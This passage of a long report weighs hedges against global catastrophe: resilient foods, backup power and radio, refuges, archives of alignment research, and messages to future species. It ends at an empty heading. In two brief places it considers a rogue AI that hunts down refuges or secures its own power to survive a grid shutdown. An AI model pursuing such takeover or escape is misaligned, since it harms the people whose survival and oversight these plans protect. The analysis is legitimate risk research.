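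*Speedrun: demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* gives a separate, self-described "extremely rough" estimate for pilot projects on such foods. It puts the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at $260 million, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The researchers' reply to The Unjournal implies about $2 million for a similar reduction. The two figures can't both be right, and the interval is so wide that neither should carry much weight.

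Estimates of how many years resilient foods would remain useful are especially doubtful now. Denkenberger and colleagues note that AGI would cut short the benefit of preparing these foods, because it would either destroy humanity or bring much better technology. If AGI arrived in five years rather than twenty, the gain in the survey version would fall from 1.5% to about 0.4%. Resilient foods could still be a very good purchase, but mainly because of wars and volcanoes. They would hedge against AI only in certain cases, such as a nuclear war that automated systems escalated.

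### Food, radio and power without industry

A cyberattack that shut down the world's power grids would stop the factories that make fertiliser and the lorries that deliver food, even though crops would still have sunlight. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues describe how a severe pandemic could do the same. In their scenario, power companies lose staff to illness and fear, so they can't repair storm damage promptly. Small blackouts unbalance the grid until power stations shut themselves down, and too few workers remain to restart them. Water supplies, telephones and fuel production then fail, as do deliveries of the spare parts needed to repair the grid. People in cities soon run out of food and water.

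The paper proposes fairly simple methods, many of them untested. Farmers could plant beans and peas, which fix their own nitrogen, and burn wood from landfills to use the ash as fertiliser. Yields would fall to pre-industrial levels, about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year, but could still feed everyone if the food reached them. Animals could pull vehicles, and sails could move cargo ships. A network of shortwave radios with protected backup power would broadcast that a plan existed and where people should go, for instance from cities to farms that needed workers for the harvest.

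Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons would cost about $20 billion, and protecting the whole world's would cost about $100 billion, not including defence against cyberattacks. The backup plan would cost around $30 million. A comparison with AI safety, similar to the later one for food, estimated the chance that the plan's 30 millionth dollar would be better spent than money on AI safety. The estimate again depended heavily on whom the researchers asked: it was 88% in a version based on a poll at an effective altruism conference and 50% in a version with one author's inputs.

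If hospitals, ports and power companies come to rely on AI systems, they will also need spare capacity to keep operating when those systems fail or when people have to turn them off. That could mean manual controls, printed procedures and staff who practise using them. A second AI system is a poor backup if it runs on the same model or in the same data centres, which is hard to avoid while three providers supply most deployments.

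### Different kinds of backup

The arithmetic of redundancy shows how much a shared weakness costs. If f is the chance that one backup fails by itself, n is the number of backups and q is the chance of a single event that destroys them all, then

P(all lost) = q + (1 − q) × fⁿ

If five backups each have a 50% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance of a single event that destroys every backup, the chance of losing them all rises to 22.5%. Having ten backups instead of five lowers it only to 20.1%, and adding more cannot bring it below 20%.

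Adding different kinds of backup helps much more than adding more of the same kind. The table shows the results if each kind has a 20% chance of a disaster that makes all backups of that kind fail, these disasters are independent across kinds, and each backup otherwise fails half the time.

| Backups | Chance that all are lost |
|---|---|
| Five of one kind | 22.5% |
| Ten of one kind | 20.1% |
| Three of one kind and two of another | 12% |
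| Five, each of a different kind | 7.8% |

In the third row, the group of three is lost 30% of the time and the group of two 40%, so both are lost 12% of the time. Five different backups do better than ten identical ones, which is a strong argument for combining submarines, islands, bunkers and food plans instead of buying more of the best one.

Even a single fleet can include some variety. Turchin and Green suggest small submarines with strong titanium hulls, which could withstand an impact or a tsunami, and larger ones suited to years of waiting in a contaminated world. But if every vessel used the same type of reactor, one design fault could disable them all. Vessels that met to exchange supplies could also spread an infection. A submarine is a separate backup only if it can survive without its island base, since one that depends on the island for food will fail if the island does.

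### Disasters that spread and an AI that searches

A virus designed with the help of AI still spreads only where people, animals or the environment carry it, so distance and isolation protect against it. The crew of a submarine already at sea when the outbreak began would have a good chance of avoiding infection. A human attacker who wanted to kill everyone might try to reach isolated groups too, and Beckstead imagines one spraying the pathogen over them from aircraft. That would be hard to do everywhere at once. In a grid failure, almost everyone survives the first day, so farms and radios matter much more than bunkers.

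Refuge advocates mostly have in mind threats with no agent behind them. Zhang and Karpur (2022), in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, propose refuges for such threats and want the refuges to double as safe places to develop medicines during a pandemic.

An AI that looks for survivors could cause every kind of refuge to fail at once. The five different backups have a 7.8% chance of all being lost. If there is also a 15% chance that the catastrophe includes an AI able to find and destroy all of them, the chance of losing everything rises to 21.6%, and adding more kinds of backup can't reduce it below 15%.

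Submarines are the best candidates for hidden refuges, since navies design them to avoid detection. Turchin and Green suggest that a refuge submarine might send out a constant signal in peacetime, so that nobody mistakes it for a warship, and turn it off in an emergency. But an AI with access to naval records would then know where to start looking. Even a slow search would probably find the refuge eventually. A refuge with a 5% chance of discovery each year has a 36% chance of staying hidden for 20 years and an 8% chance of staying hidden for 50. Having several refuges would help less than if each had to be found independently, because an AI that found one could learn from its records or occupants where the others were.

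Spare capacity could be more useful before a takeover is complete. The 2021 paper mentions that people might shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Today that would probably cause mass starvation, so a government would hesitate even if it was fairly sure of the danger. It would hesitate less if it had tested plans to feed people and communicate without the grid, so those plans would help prevent a takeover as well as hedge against one. The shutdown would still fail against an AI that had secured its own power supply, and a shutdown prompted by a false alarm would cause the collapse that the plans were meant to soften.

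## Archives that help survivors rebuild

Backup food and power would keep people alive through the first years after a collapse. An archive would help later, as survivors or their descendants restored industry, which could take decades or centuries. It might also prepare them for when they could build advanced AI again.

### The danger of a second attempt

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks civilisation would probably recover from almost anything short of extinction. If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, about 8 million would remain, and he puts the chance that their descendants regain today's technology at well over 95%. But in an essay on rerunning the "time of perils", the dangerous period in Thorstad's model, he argues that recovery isn't enough to make such a catastrophe much less important for the long-term future than extinction, because the recovered society would have to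 face the dangers of advanced AI again.

He defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technology it had at least 100 years earlier. Sisyphus risk is the extra existential risk that comes from possible setbacks. He names it after the man in Greek myth who must keep pushing the same boulder uphill. A rerun happens when a civilisation that has recovered from collapse develops advanced AI a second time.

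In his basic model, humanity first has to get through the arrival of superintelligent AI, with a probability p of existential catastrophe. If it succeeds, there is a probability q that a later pandemic, war or failed AI takeover sets it back. If the rerun is as dangerous as the first run, the total risk is

P = p + (1 − p) × q × p

If p and q are both 10%, the first run contributes 10 percentage points. The rerun contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 points, for a total of 10.9%.

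Civilisation could also suffer several setbacks. If E is the chance that it eventually meets an existential catastrophe, each setback returns it to the start, where it faces E again:

E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × q)

With the same inputs, E is 10.99%, so the third and later runs add less than a tenth of a percentage point. They matter more when setbacks are common. If q is 50%, E rises to 18.2%.

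The rerun could be safer than the first run if survivors are more cautious, or more dangerous if they have worse governments and fewer natural resources. MacAskill expects it to be riskier because he suspects that today's society will handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If the risk is 5% in the first run and 20% in the rerun, and the chance of a setback is 10%, Sisyphus risk is about 2%, or roughly 40% of the first run's risk.

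The model also changes how other dangers compare. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. If there were also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that set civilization back after superintelligence, and a 10% existential risk in the rerun, nuclear war would indirectly add about 0.5 percentage points of risk, five times its direct contribution.

Even so, MacAskill finds that a one-point cut in p usually does more good than a one-point cut in q. Cutting p reduces the risk in every run, while cutting q helps only by making extra runs less likely. In the repeated model, cutting q does more only if p × (1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. If the first-run risk p is 10%, the setback probability q must be above 91%, and if p is 50%, q must be above 75%. With both at 10%, a point off p is worth ten times as much as a point off q. In that case, work on setbacks would still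 be the better purchase if it cost less than a tenth as much per point.

A commenter on the essay reasonably objected that the 10% risk might reflect a 10% chance that nobody can align superintelligent AI and a 90% chance that it is easy. In that case, a society that survived the first run would know that alignment was easy, and its successors would face almost no risk. The rerun is dangerous only to the extent that success depended on luck, or on people and institutions that the collapse destroyed. MacAskill agreed that this makes the rerun less risky than the first run.

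His formula also assumes that the setback follows a successful first run. A pandemic that destroyed industry before anyone built superintelligent AI would delay the first run without adding another. The society that recovered might handle that run better or worse than ours would, but it could inherit only unfinished research on how to handle it.

### What an archive could add

MacAskill recommends storing knowledge on durable media but doesn't calculate the benefit. His formula gives an estimate if we add two inputs, both invented here: a 20% chance that a recovering society uses an archive, and a halving of the rerun's risk if it does. With p and q still at 10%, the average risk in the rerun falls from 10% to 9%, and the total risk falls from 10.9% to 10.81%.

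That gain of 0.09 percentage points is a tenth of the Sisyphus risk. If everybody used the archive and it made the rerun completely safe, the gain would be only 0.9 points. With a 1% chance of use and a 5% reduction in the rerun's risk, the gain would be 0.00045 points.

Even that could be good value. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for prevention imply that $200 million would cut risk by 0.00005 points, although that is the risk of a global catastrophe, not an existential one. A set of papers on AI safety would also cost much less than $200 million. But the archive's estimated gain is the product of several guesses, and 10% may be far too high for q. Another commenter argued that robots and AI systems don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and that a small number of them could preserve expertise in almost every field. If so, a pandemic after superintelligence might kill many people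 without setting technology back at all.

If the chance of a collapse before superintelligence is 1%, the gain from the same archive is 1% × 20% × 5 percentage points, or 0.01 percentage points.

### Why knowledge about alignment might disappear

Alignment knowledge is what people know about making AI systems pursue intended goals. Most of what they have written down is on computers, and computer storage lasts only while someone maintains it. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks, so a working system has to periodically read and rewrite the data (DSHR's Blog, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, 2026). Without power, these drives may hold their data for as little as a year, according to APTrust's *Exploring Trends in Archival Storage* (2025). Hard disks keep their magnetic pattern for longer, but their moving parts can seize up after decades of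 disuse.

A readable file is also useless without a machine that can run it. To restart an old AI system, survivors would need working chips, the right operating system and drivers, and many other programs, some of which check a licence with a distant server before they start. Capacitors dry out and solder joints crack, so an inherited data centre might be beyond repair by the time a society could power it again.

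The unwritten part of alignment research is probably even more fragile. Researchers learn which training methods work in practice, how to interpret odd behaviour and which promising ideas have failed, and much of this never gets into a paper. Farming skills would survive because millions of people have them, but very few people work on alignment. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed there would be 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives. A collapse that killed 99% of people at random would leave about five, probably in different countries and occupied with finding food.

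Several readers of MacAskill's essay were more optimistic. Files are easy to copy, so data can outlive any one device as long as someone keeps making new devices. If recovery took less than a century, some disks built for harsh conditions might still be readable, and ordinary books certainly would be. The main ideas behind modern AI might fit into one small book. Survivors with a few working AI systems could also ask them how to keep the hardware running long enough to move the data onto something more durable.

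A rebuilding society would also have strong economic reasons to study its predecessor. Many of today's richest people correctly guessed which technologies would matter, and investors and scientists could learn from old records which ones to pursue. Historians would be fascinated too. People might therefore put enormous effort into deciphering old drives, especially once they were close to building advanced AI.

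This is a persuasive reason to expect people to look for old knowledge, but they cannot restore charge that leaked away centuries before. The profit motive would also direct the search mainly towards making AI powerful. The prospects for the rerun depend on how much knowledge about alignment survives compared with knowledge about building capable systems. A society that recovered only the knowledge of how to build capable systems could be worse off than one that recovered neither, because it would have less time to prepare for the danger.

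Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods without an archive. Some current methods, such as training a system by rewarding the answers people want, closely resemble the methods that make AI useful, so anyone able to build advanced AI would probably find them again. An archive would help most if safety depends on ideas that developers wouldn't come across while building AI.

### Which storage media would survive

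Commercial storage probably won't solve the problem. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, put the 2025 price of a terabyte at about $66 on flash chips, $15 on hard disks and $2 on tape. They expect no viable alternative to these three within ten years. They work for IBM's tape business, so they have an interest in that forecast, but DSHR's Blog has long made a similar argument about the poor economics of new archival media. Survivors would need much less space than data centres, which need to store huge amounts of data cheaply, but they would have to be able to read what was there.

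Paper is more practical for archiving a selection of texts than for archiving everything. A printed page holds roughly 3,000 characters, so the text of the English Wikipedia, at about 20 gigabytes, would fill more than 13,000 volumes of 500 pages. A thousand research papers of 20 pages each would fill 40 such volumes, which are easy to print and store.

Glass can hold far more. Microsoft's Project Silica used very short laser pulses to write hundreds of layers of marks inside a glass plate. Black (2026), who directed the research, reports in *Project Silica* that a plate holds 4.8 terabytes with the original method, or 2 terabytes with a newer one that needs simpler equipment. Microsoft's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* reports that the newer method works in borosilicate glass, the ordinary kind used for oven doors. Tests suggest the data would last more than 10,000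 years.

That lifetime is an extrapolation from laboratory ageing tests, and it doesn't account for breakage or theft. Writing a full 4.8-terabyte plate takes more than 18 days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years*. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. The biggest drawback for survivors is that they would need a special microscope and machine-learning software to read the plates. A commenter on *Announcing the EA Archive*, which introduces a downloadable collection of writing from the effective altruism movement, raises the same objection to both glass and DNA.

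Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) etched QR codes, the square patterns that phones can scan, into the surface of fused silica (*Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*). An ordinary optical microscope can photograph the codes, and software then fills in missing areas, decodes each square and puts the pieces in order. The researchers estimate a capacity of 2.85 gigabytes per disc.

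The largest test pattern had 53 × 53 squares and took 33 seconds to write. Even if every square carried one bit of data, filling a whole disc at that speed would take more than eight years, but 10 megabytes of text, about seven volumes, would take 11 days. A reader would need a camera, a computer and an explanation of QR codes, or would have to decode the patterns by hand, which would be very slow.

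DNA is much denser than any of these. According to Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage*, a cubic centimetre could hold hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and storage currently costs about $100 per megabyte. The article says that if the price fell 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, DNA would be only two to three times as expensive as tape. That doesn't fit Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, because even after the larger fall, a terabyte of DNA would cost about $10,000, or 5,000 times as much as tape.

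A start-up called Atlas already sells DNA storage and claims to fit 60 petabytes in 60 cubic inches, according to Tom's Hardware's *World's first scalable DNA data storage offering announced*. That is about 60 terabytes per cubic centimetre, over a thousand times less than the theoretical figure. Reading the data requires a DNA sequencer, which a recovering society would build very late in its recovery.

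The table compares the options. Several of the lifetimes it lists come from *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong that describes its own research as a "shallow dive".

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | Capacity | Cost | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | About 1.5 megabytes of text in a 500-page volume | Low per page, but bulky | Good light |
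| Microfilm | Centuries | 400 pages in the area of one, if each is shrunk 20-fold in height and width | Low per page | Light and a strong lens |
| Etched metal | Possibly very long, but uncertain for fine lettering | Similar to paper, or more with tiny letters | High per page | Good light, or a lens |
| Film in the Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | High if the film holds digital code | A fee to the archive | A lens for pictures of pages; a scanner and computer for code |
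| Project Silica glass | More than 10,000 years | 2 or 4.8 terabytes per plate | Cheap glass, but an expensive laser | A special microscope and machine-learning software |
| Glass etched with QR codes | Very long, though not tested over time | About 2.85 gigabytes per disc | Slow and specialised writing | An ordinary microscope, a camera and software |
| DNA | Possibly thousands of years | Hundreds of petabytes per cubic centimetre in theory | About $100,000 per gigabyte | A DNA sequencer and a computer |

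Metal records may not survive for very long periods, according to comments on the LessWrong proposal, because cheap metals corrode and people melt down expensive ones. Stainless steel corrodes slowly, but a millimetre of damage that hardly matters to a beam two centimetres thick would erase letters a tenth of a millimetre deep. The longest outdoor test of stainless steel that one commenter could find lasted ten years. Stone is expensive to engrave. Monumental masons charge around £1.95 a letter, so a page of 3,000 characters would cost about £5,850.

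No medium is best at everything, so an archive could use several, ordered by how hard they are to read. Plain paper would come first and include instructions for making lenses. Microfilm would hold a much larger library for readers who had lenses, and glass could hold the rest for a society that had computers again. The instructions for each stage would have to be readable at the stage before it.

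The archive's location is also a compromise between protection and access. A sealed vault in the Arctic protects its contents well, but few survivors would know about it or be able to get there. Survivors could easily find a book in a town library, but they might burn it for heat. As with refuges, it is safer to have both many cheap copies in ordinary places and a few well-protected ones.

### Restart manuals and general science

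The cheapest proposal, from the forum post *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, is to send paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and the ten most important books to 100 places unlikely to suffer the same disaster. These places could include New Zealand, an Antarctic research station, a few nuclear bunkers and some submarines.

Books can't teach everything, though. Someone who has read about smelting still has to learn how hot iron looks when it is ready. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a similar archive on the Moon, whose curators would seek out unwritten technical processes and knowledge from groups that existing databases neglect. It also mentions keeping physical items such as crop samples. A lunar archive would be safe from most disasters on Earth, but survivors would need a working receiver to use it. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation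 of Humanity's Data on the Moon* describes a 2007 plan for a lunar archive that would have sent its data to terminals on Earth.

A reply to the restart-manual post suggests also placing equipment and trained people in likely safe havens. New Zealand imports much of its technology, so a survivor there with an encyclopaedia might know how a ball bearing works but be unable to make one. Subsidies could keep the necessary industries going locally. These industries needn't be modern, since the lathes and furnaces of 1900 would be more useful at first than a chip factory. This approach would cost far more than books but would preserve skills that books can't.

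It is hard to say how much stored knowledge would speed recovery. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In eight of them, society can collapse if it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a time and restarts with part of its original stock of resources. In the other two, society never collapses. In the simulations, how fast resources ran down and what fraction was available after a collapse had the largest effects on the share of time a civilisation was active.

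In one scenario, an authoritarian society short of resources begins with 400 units and uses 1.2 a year. After a collapse, it lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 15% of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 50 years. It is therefore active for 50 years out of every 90, if no random disaster intervenes. If it restarts with 30% of the original stock instead, it is active for 100 years out of every 140.

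Blanco and colleagues associate a high recovery fraction with good planning and strong institutional memory, but this is only weak support for archives. They chose the values to fit their stories about each future and did not measure them. In their equations, technology that survives a collapse also has no effect on the supply of resources or the timing of the next collapse. An archive would help in this model only if it taught people to use less or to recover more from the ruins.

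*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a forum post with several models of repeated collapse, suggests that later civilisations may find it harder to industrialise because each one tends to use the easiest coal, oil and phosphorus first. If humanity has only a few realistic attempts, saving resources for later ones may matter more than speeding up the next recovery. An archive could help by including manuals for industry that runs on wood, water power and scrap metal rather than on coal that earlier civilisations have used up.

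General knowledge would also give an advantage to whoever found it first. A commenter on the restart-manual post imagines one group reaching the industrial age within decades while its neighbours still use stone tools. The commenter suggests locking the later parts of the manual until readers pass tests of their values. But readers could lie on the tests, and a lock strong enough to keep out tyrants might keep out everyone else too. Scattering copies widely would do more to prevent a monopoly.

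### Preserving alignment research and continuing it

The LessWrong proposal focuses on alignment research. It would turn a dataset of the field's papers and posts, which the research group EleutherAI was assembling, into "alignment backup kits". People around the world would receive small grants to store the kits somewhere safe. Basic kits would contain work done before the collapse, and advanced kits would include equipment for adding new work afterwards.

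The second half of the plan is to keep some researchers working. Organisers would draw up a list of researchers and arrange transport to havens stocked with supplies. Each haven would need land or fishing grounds that produced more food than its residents ate, so that some of them could do research. It should be far from large cities but close enough to reach, and people should live there before the disaster. It would also need strict rules about admission, because too many newcomers could exhaust the food.

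After a collapse, survivors could have more time for research before anyone can build advanced AI again. The collapse would remove the chip factories and huge amounts of electricity that advanced AI requires, while some theoretical research needs little more than paper. Twenty researchers working for 50 years would put in 1,000 years of work, as much as 500 researchers do in two. The researchers could also pass on the judgement that papers leave out. A commenter thought this was perhaps as important as the archive itself, since newcomers may never reconstruct intuitions that took experts years to develop.

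But the 1,000 years would be less productive than they sound. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on large AI systems, which the haven couldn't run. After 50 years the founders would be dead or retired, and a village of farmers would have to train new researchers in a subject with no practical use for generations. The haven would also share the weaknesses of other refuges. The archive is the more plausible half of the proposal because it is cheap and can survive without a community.

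Another commenter worried that the havens would look bad to the public, since films often cast the privileged few who escape a disaster as villains. Someone also suggested that a severe war or pandemic might improve humanity's chances with AI by slowing its development, and a reader asked whether a person who believed this might try to cause one. Such a collapse would kill billions of people, and MacAskill thinks the second attempt at developing AI would probably be more dangerous than the first. The case for preserving research doesn't depend on a collapse being useful, and its supporters would do well to reject that idea openly.

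### Could an archive lead survivors into the same danger?

A commenter on the restart-manual post argues that technology is the most likely cause of a future collapse, so an archive of everything we consider important could lead the next civilisation into the same catastrophe. A very durable archive might do so repeatedly. The commenter suggests choosing the contents carefully, for example by describing thorium reactors but not uranium ones.

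A faster recovery makes developing AI a second time riskier if machines advance faster than the institutions that have to control them, or if investors who know that AI is possible fund it heavily from early on. Reaching advanced AI in 200 years instead of 400 doesn't add risk by itself. Archivists who include alignment research hope to reduce the risk by having safety knowledge ready before anyone needs it.

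A restart manual also raises the chance of recovery. With MacAskill's lower figure, survivors have a 95% chance of recovering. If the recovered civilisation then has a 10% risk of permanent failure, the total chance of permanent failure after a collapse is 5% plus 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. The table uses invented effects to show how different archives would change this total if survivors used them.

| Archive | Chance of recovery | Risk in the rerun | Chance of permanent failure |
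|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Restart manual with no effect on the rerun | 96% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Restart manual that makes the rerun riskier | 96% | 11% | 14.6% |
| Alignment research that halves the rerun's risk | 95% | 5% | 9.8% |

A one-point rise in the rerun's risk is enough to cancel a one-point gain in the chance of recovery. If MacAskill is right that recovery is very likely anyway, a manual has little room to improve it, and its effect on the rerun matters more. Someone who thinks recovery is only about 50% likely should value the manual much more. The manual could also save lives in the early years, which this table leaves out.

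Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the archive would achieve less than its supporters hope, because survivors could still find that knowledge in university libraries, machines and wrecked data centres. Omitting uranium reactors, for example, would have little effect if a physics textbook survived in the next town. Some useful knowledge also can't be separated from its dangers, since the electrical engineering that gives people refrigerators and water pumps eventually gives them computers too.

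In AI, it is especially hard to separate knowledge that is safe to archive from knowledge that is dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For example, a paper on training a system to follow instructions reliably also explains how to make a more useful product. Curators could leave out training recipes and keep descriptions of failures, the tests that revealed them and the rules developers wished they had adopted earlier. These would still help a careless developer a little, but much less than a working method would.

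A history of the collapse could be among the safest and most useful items to archive. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* predicts that survivors with a detailed chronology of the disaster would care more about such risks than we do. MacAskill doubts that such memories last, and notes that the 1918 influenza did not seem to prepare the world for COVID-19. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that experience with earlier pandemics had probably helped scientists develop vaccines quickly. Survivors who read how AI went wrong would also learn that advanced AI is possible, which could start a race to build it. But a society living among the remains of data centres would probably work that out anyway, and would be better off knowing what happened to the people who built them.

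## Messages for a civilisation after humanity

If a catastrophe leaves no survivors, the next reader of any archive would have to be another species, which might not exist for 100 million years. In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins compares leaving a message for such a reader to a castaway on a desert island putting a note in a bottle. Since rescue is unlikely, the castaway might simply describe who he was and how he came to be stranded. Others have proposed messages in the hope that the readers would learn from our mistakes, or even bring humans back.

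### Christiano's estimate

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated in *Sending a message to the future* (2018) that spending about $10 million on such a message could reduce the badness of extinction from causes other than AI by about 1/300. On that estimate, the message would save 0.33% of the loss, three times as much as the printed archive in the earlier examples.

Christiano explained some of his reasoning in an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). If a disaster killed every animal larger than a lizard, he thinks it more likely than not that the lizards' descendants would eventually build a spacefaring civilisation. Wiblin recalled that a careful message was supposed to improve the new civilisation's odds of survival by one percentage point. The reconstruction below uses those two statements and fills the gaps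 with invented figures that lead to Christiano's total.

| Assumption | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe leaves lizards or similar animals alive | 80% | Invented |
| A technological species evolves from them in time | 70% | Christiano's "more likely than not" |
| That species finds the message early enough to use it | 75% | Invented |
| It understands the message | 80% | Invented |
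| The advice raises its chance of surviving | 1 percentage point | Wiblin's recollection |
| All five multiplied | 0.336%, or about 1/300 | |

The total also counts the new species' future as equal to ours, which is a value judgement. Christiano would prefer humans to continue but would be happy for the lizards to take over. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that a future in which another species colonises space may be worse than one in which humans do. If the lizards' future is worth half as much as ours, the message saves 1/600.

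The weakest figures are the chance of discovery and the value of the advice, because nobody has ever left a message for 100 million years and no civilisation has ever received one. The next table varies both and holds the other three factors constant.

| Chance that the species finds the message | Advice adds 3 points | Advice adds 1 point | Advice adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/3,000 |
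| 25% | 1/300 | 1/900 | 1/9,000 |
| 1% | 1/7,400 | 1/22,000 | 1/220,000 |

The first factor is also uncertain. In the interview, Christiano says that if humans died out now, most of the Earth's ecosystem would probably die too. If there is a 20% chance that suitable animals survive, the original estimate falls to about 1/1,200.

By 2019 Christiano also thought $100 million a more realistic price than $10 million. If the chance of extinction without a lasting AI is 0.1%, a message that saves 1/300 of the loss is worth as much as cutting that chance by 0.00033 percentage points. That is about 13 times the reduction $100 million would buy at the rate of Shulman and Thornley's prevention package. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the message does less than a fifth as much good per dollar as the package. Unlike the message, prevention also protects people alive today. Christiano says that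 a direct way to reduce AI risk would probably be a better use of resources.

### Why the estimate leaves out AI

The message is useful only if humans die out without destroying the rest of life and without being replaced by AI systems with very different goals. An AI that ran the planet could keep a new species from evolving just by covering the land with factories, and it could dig up the message. Either would reduce one of the five factors to zero. If nine-tenths of all extinction risk involves an AI that outlasts humanity, the message reduces the total loss from extinction by only 1/3,000.

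The restriction should depend on what remains afterwards, not on what caused the deaths. If an AI system killed everyone and then stopped running, the lizards would have as much time as they would after a pandemic. The warning might be more valuable in that case, since its readers could build AI themselves. Christiano would want to tell them that we came to see AI alignment as a serious problem, so that some of them could start work on it much earlier than they otherwise would.

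He tests what to include by imagining that we are writing to people in 1700. We could send them what social science has learned about keeping the peace, and describe solar panels but not nuclear weapons. Leaving out dangerous knowledge would achieve more here than in an archive for human survivors, because after 100 million years few ruins would be left to learn it from.

### Getting noticed and understood

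Christiano expected that leaving a lasting landmark would be easy, but found that almost everything fails. Over hundreds of millions of years, erosion wears down even very hard rock, and most of what is now the Earth's surface ends up somewhere else. The leading suggestion when he gave the interview was to use a huge magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a young civilisation would notice early and is unlikely to shift much as the continents move. Radioactive waste might also work as a marker.

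Another option is to bury thousands of messages, each with a map of all the others, so that readers need to find only one. If each of 300 sites had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%. But if continental drift has rearranged the landmarks used in every map, finding one site won't lead anyone to the rest.

The readers would share no language with us and perhaps few concepts. Wiblin doubted that they could understand any message. He cited a warning drafted for nuclear waste sites, which he thought would strike future people as religious and make them want to dig. Christiano replied that a short sign gives readers too little to work with, but a message could be enormous. It might explain 10,000 concepts, with 100 pictures and 100 sentences for each, and use every known method of teaching a language. A civilisation that found it would probably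 treat studying it as the most important research project in the world.

That answer works well for steam engines, which are easy to draw, but less well for advice about institutions or AI. Christiano agrees that technology seems easier to communicate than philosophy. Unfortunately, the material that is harder to communicate would also help the readers most to survive.

### An archive on the Moon

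*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (2018), by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, proposes storing data on the Moon to avoid the problem of the Earth's changing surface. Turchin also worked on submarine refuges and Denkenberger on resilient foods, both hedges discussed earlier.

They think a new civilisation is most likely to appear in one of two periods. If some humans survive, it could appear in roughly 10,000 years, and bunkers on Earth would preserve the data well enough until then. If no humans survive, it would have to come from a different line of animals, in something like 100 million years. A date in between is less likely, because it would take a catastrophe that killed humans but spared the other great apes.

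Turchin and Denkenberger give no probability for the second case. They argue that complex life has about 600 million years left, roughly as long as it has existed so far, and that this should be enough time for another intelligent species to evolve. The argument is rather thin because, as far as anyone knows, a technological species has evolved only once in that time. A single case is poor evidence of the odds, since nobody would exist to ask about them on a planet where no such species had evolved. They also set aside two arguments that would lower the odds, on the grounds that neither makes success impossible.

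The Moon has no weather or moving plates, and tiny meteorites wear away only 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of its surface per million years. But a one-kilogram meteorite hits any given 10-by-10-metre square about once in 25 million years, with the force of 100 kilograms of TNT, so a lander on the surface probably wouldn't last long enough. A small capsule buried a few metres down, where the temperature is steady, should survive.

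Frozen tissue is harder to preserve. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that it must stay below about −196°C for the whole 100 million years, which is possible only in craters near the poles that sunlight never reaches. They name Shackleton and Hermite craters as the natural places for the message, but by their own figures only Hermite is cold enough for tissue, since Shackleton is slightly too warm at about −184°C.

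Nobody on Earth can see into those craters, so the archive also needs a beacon. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest drawing an arrow on the near side of the Moon with at least ten artificial craters. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres wide to be visible through a one-metre telescope of the early twentieth century, and making one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes. Ten-tonne rocket stages from the Apollo missions left craters only about 40 metres wide, and researchers did not find one of them until 2016.

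Smaller craters would be far cheaper, but readers would discover them only after sending spacecraft to the Moon. That may be too late, because humans were worrying about advanced AI within a lifetime of first photographing the Moon from orbit in the 1960s. Ten-metre craters could also carry a short text, though a square kilometre of them would hold only 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 letters. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore divide the message into a brief, urgent warning on the near side and a full archive in a polar crater. Their cheaper ideas for a beacon include radar-reflecting strips of aluminium foil and low stone walls that cast long shadows at sunset.

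| Stage | What it would include | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discs on landers that are going anyway | Under 1 kilogram and under 1 terabyte, with no proper beacon | About $1 million for a single payload; several million for a good message copied to many missions |
| A dedicated lander | A drill, a deeper hole, a surface drawing and a recorder | About $1 billion |
| A colony of 10 to 100 people | Vaults tens or hundreds of metres down and very large drawings | From $10 billion to over $1 trillion |

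People may not know what is going to kill them until days before it does, so the recorder would store about 100 kilobytes of news from Earth each day. If the transmissions stopped, it would drop the disc down a hole and cover it, preserving an account of the final days for the readers.

Messages could instead be stored on Earth. Finland has built a repository for nuclear waste 420 metres down in very old granite, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest putting copies in similar tunnels for a small fraction of the repository's cost. The waste would be mostly harmless after 100 million years, but it might still be dangerous after 10,000, so human survivors could be harmed if a marker led them to dig there.

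### Asking to be brought back

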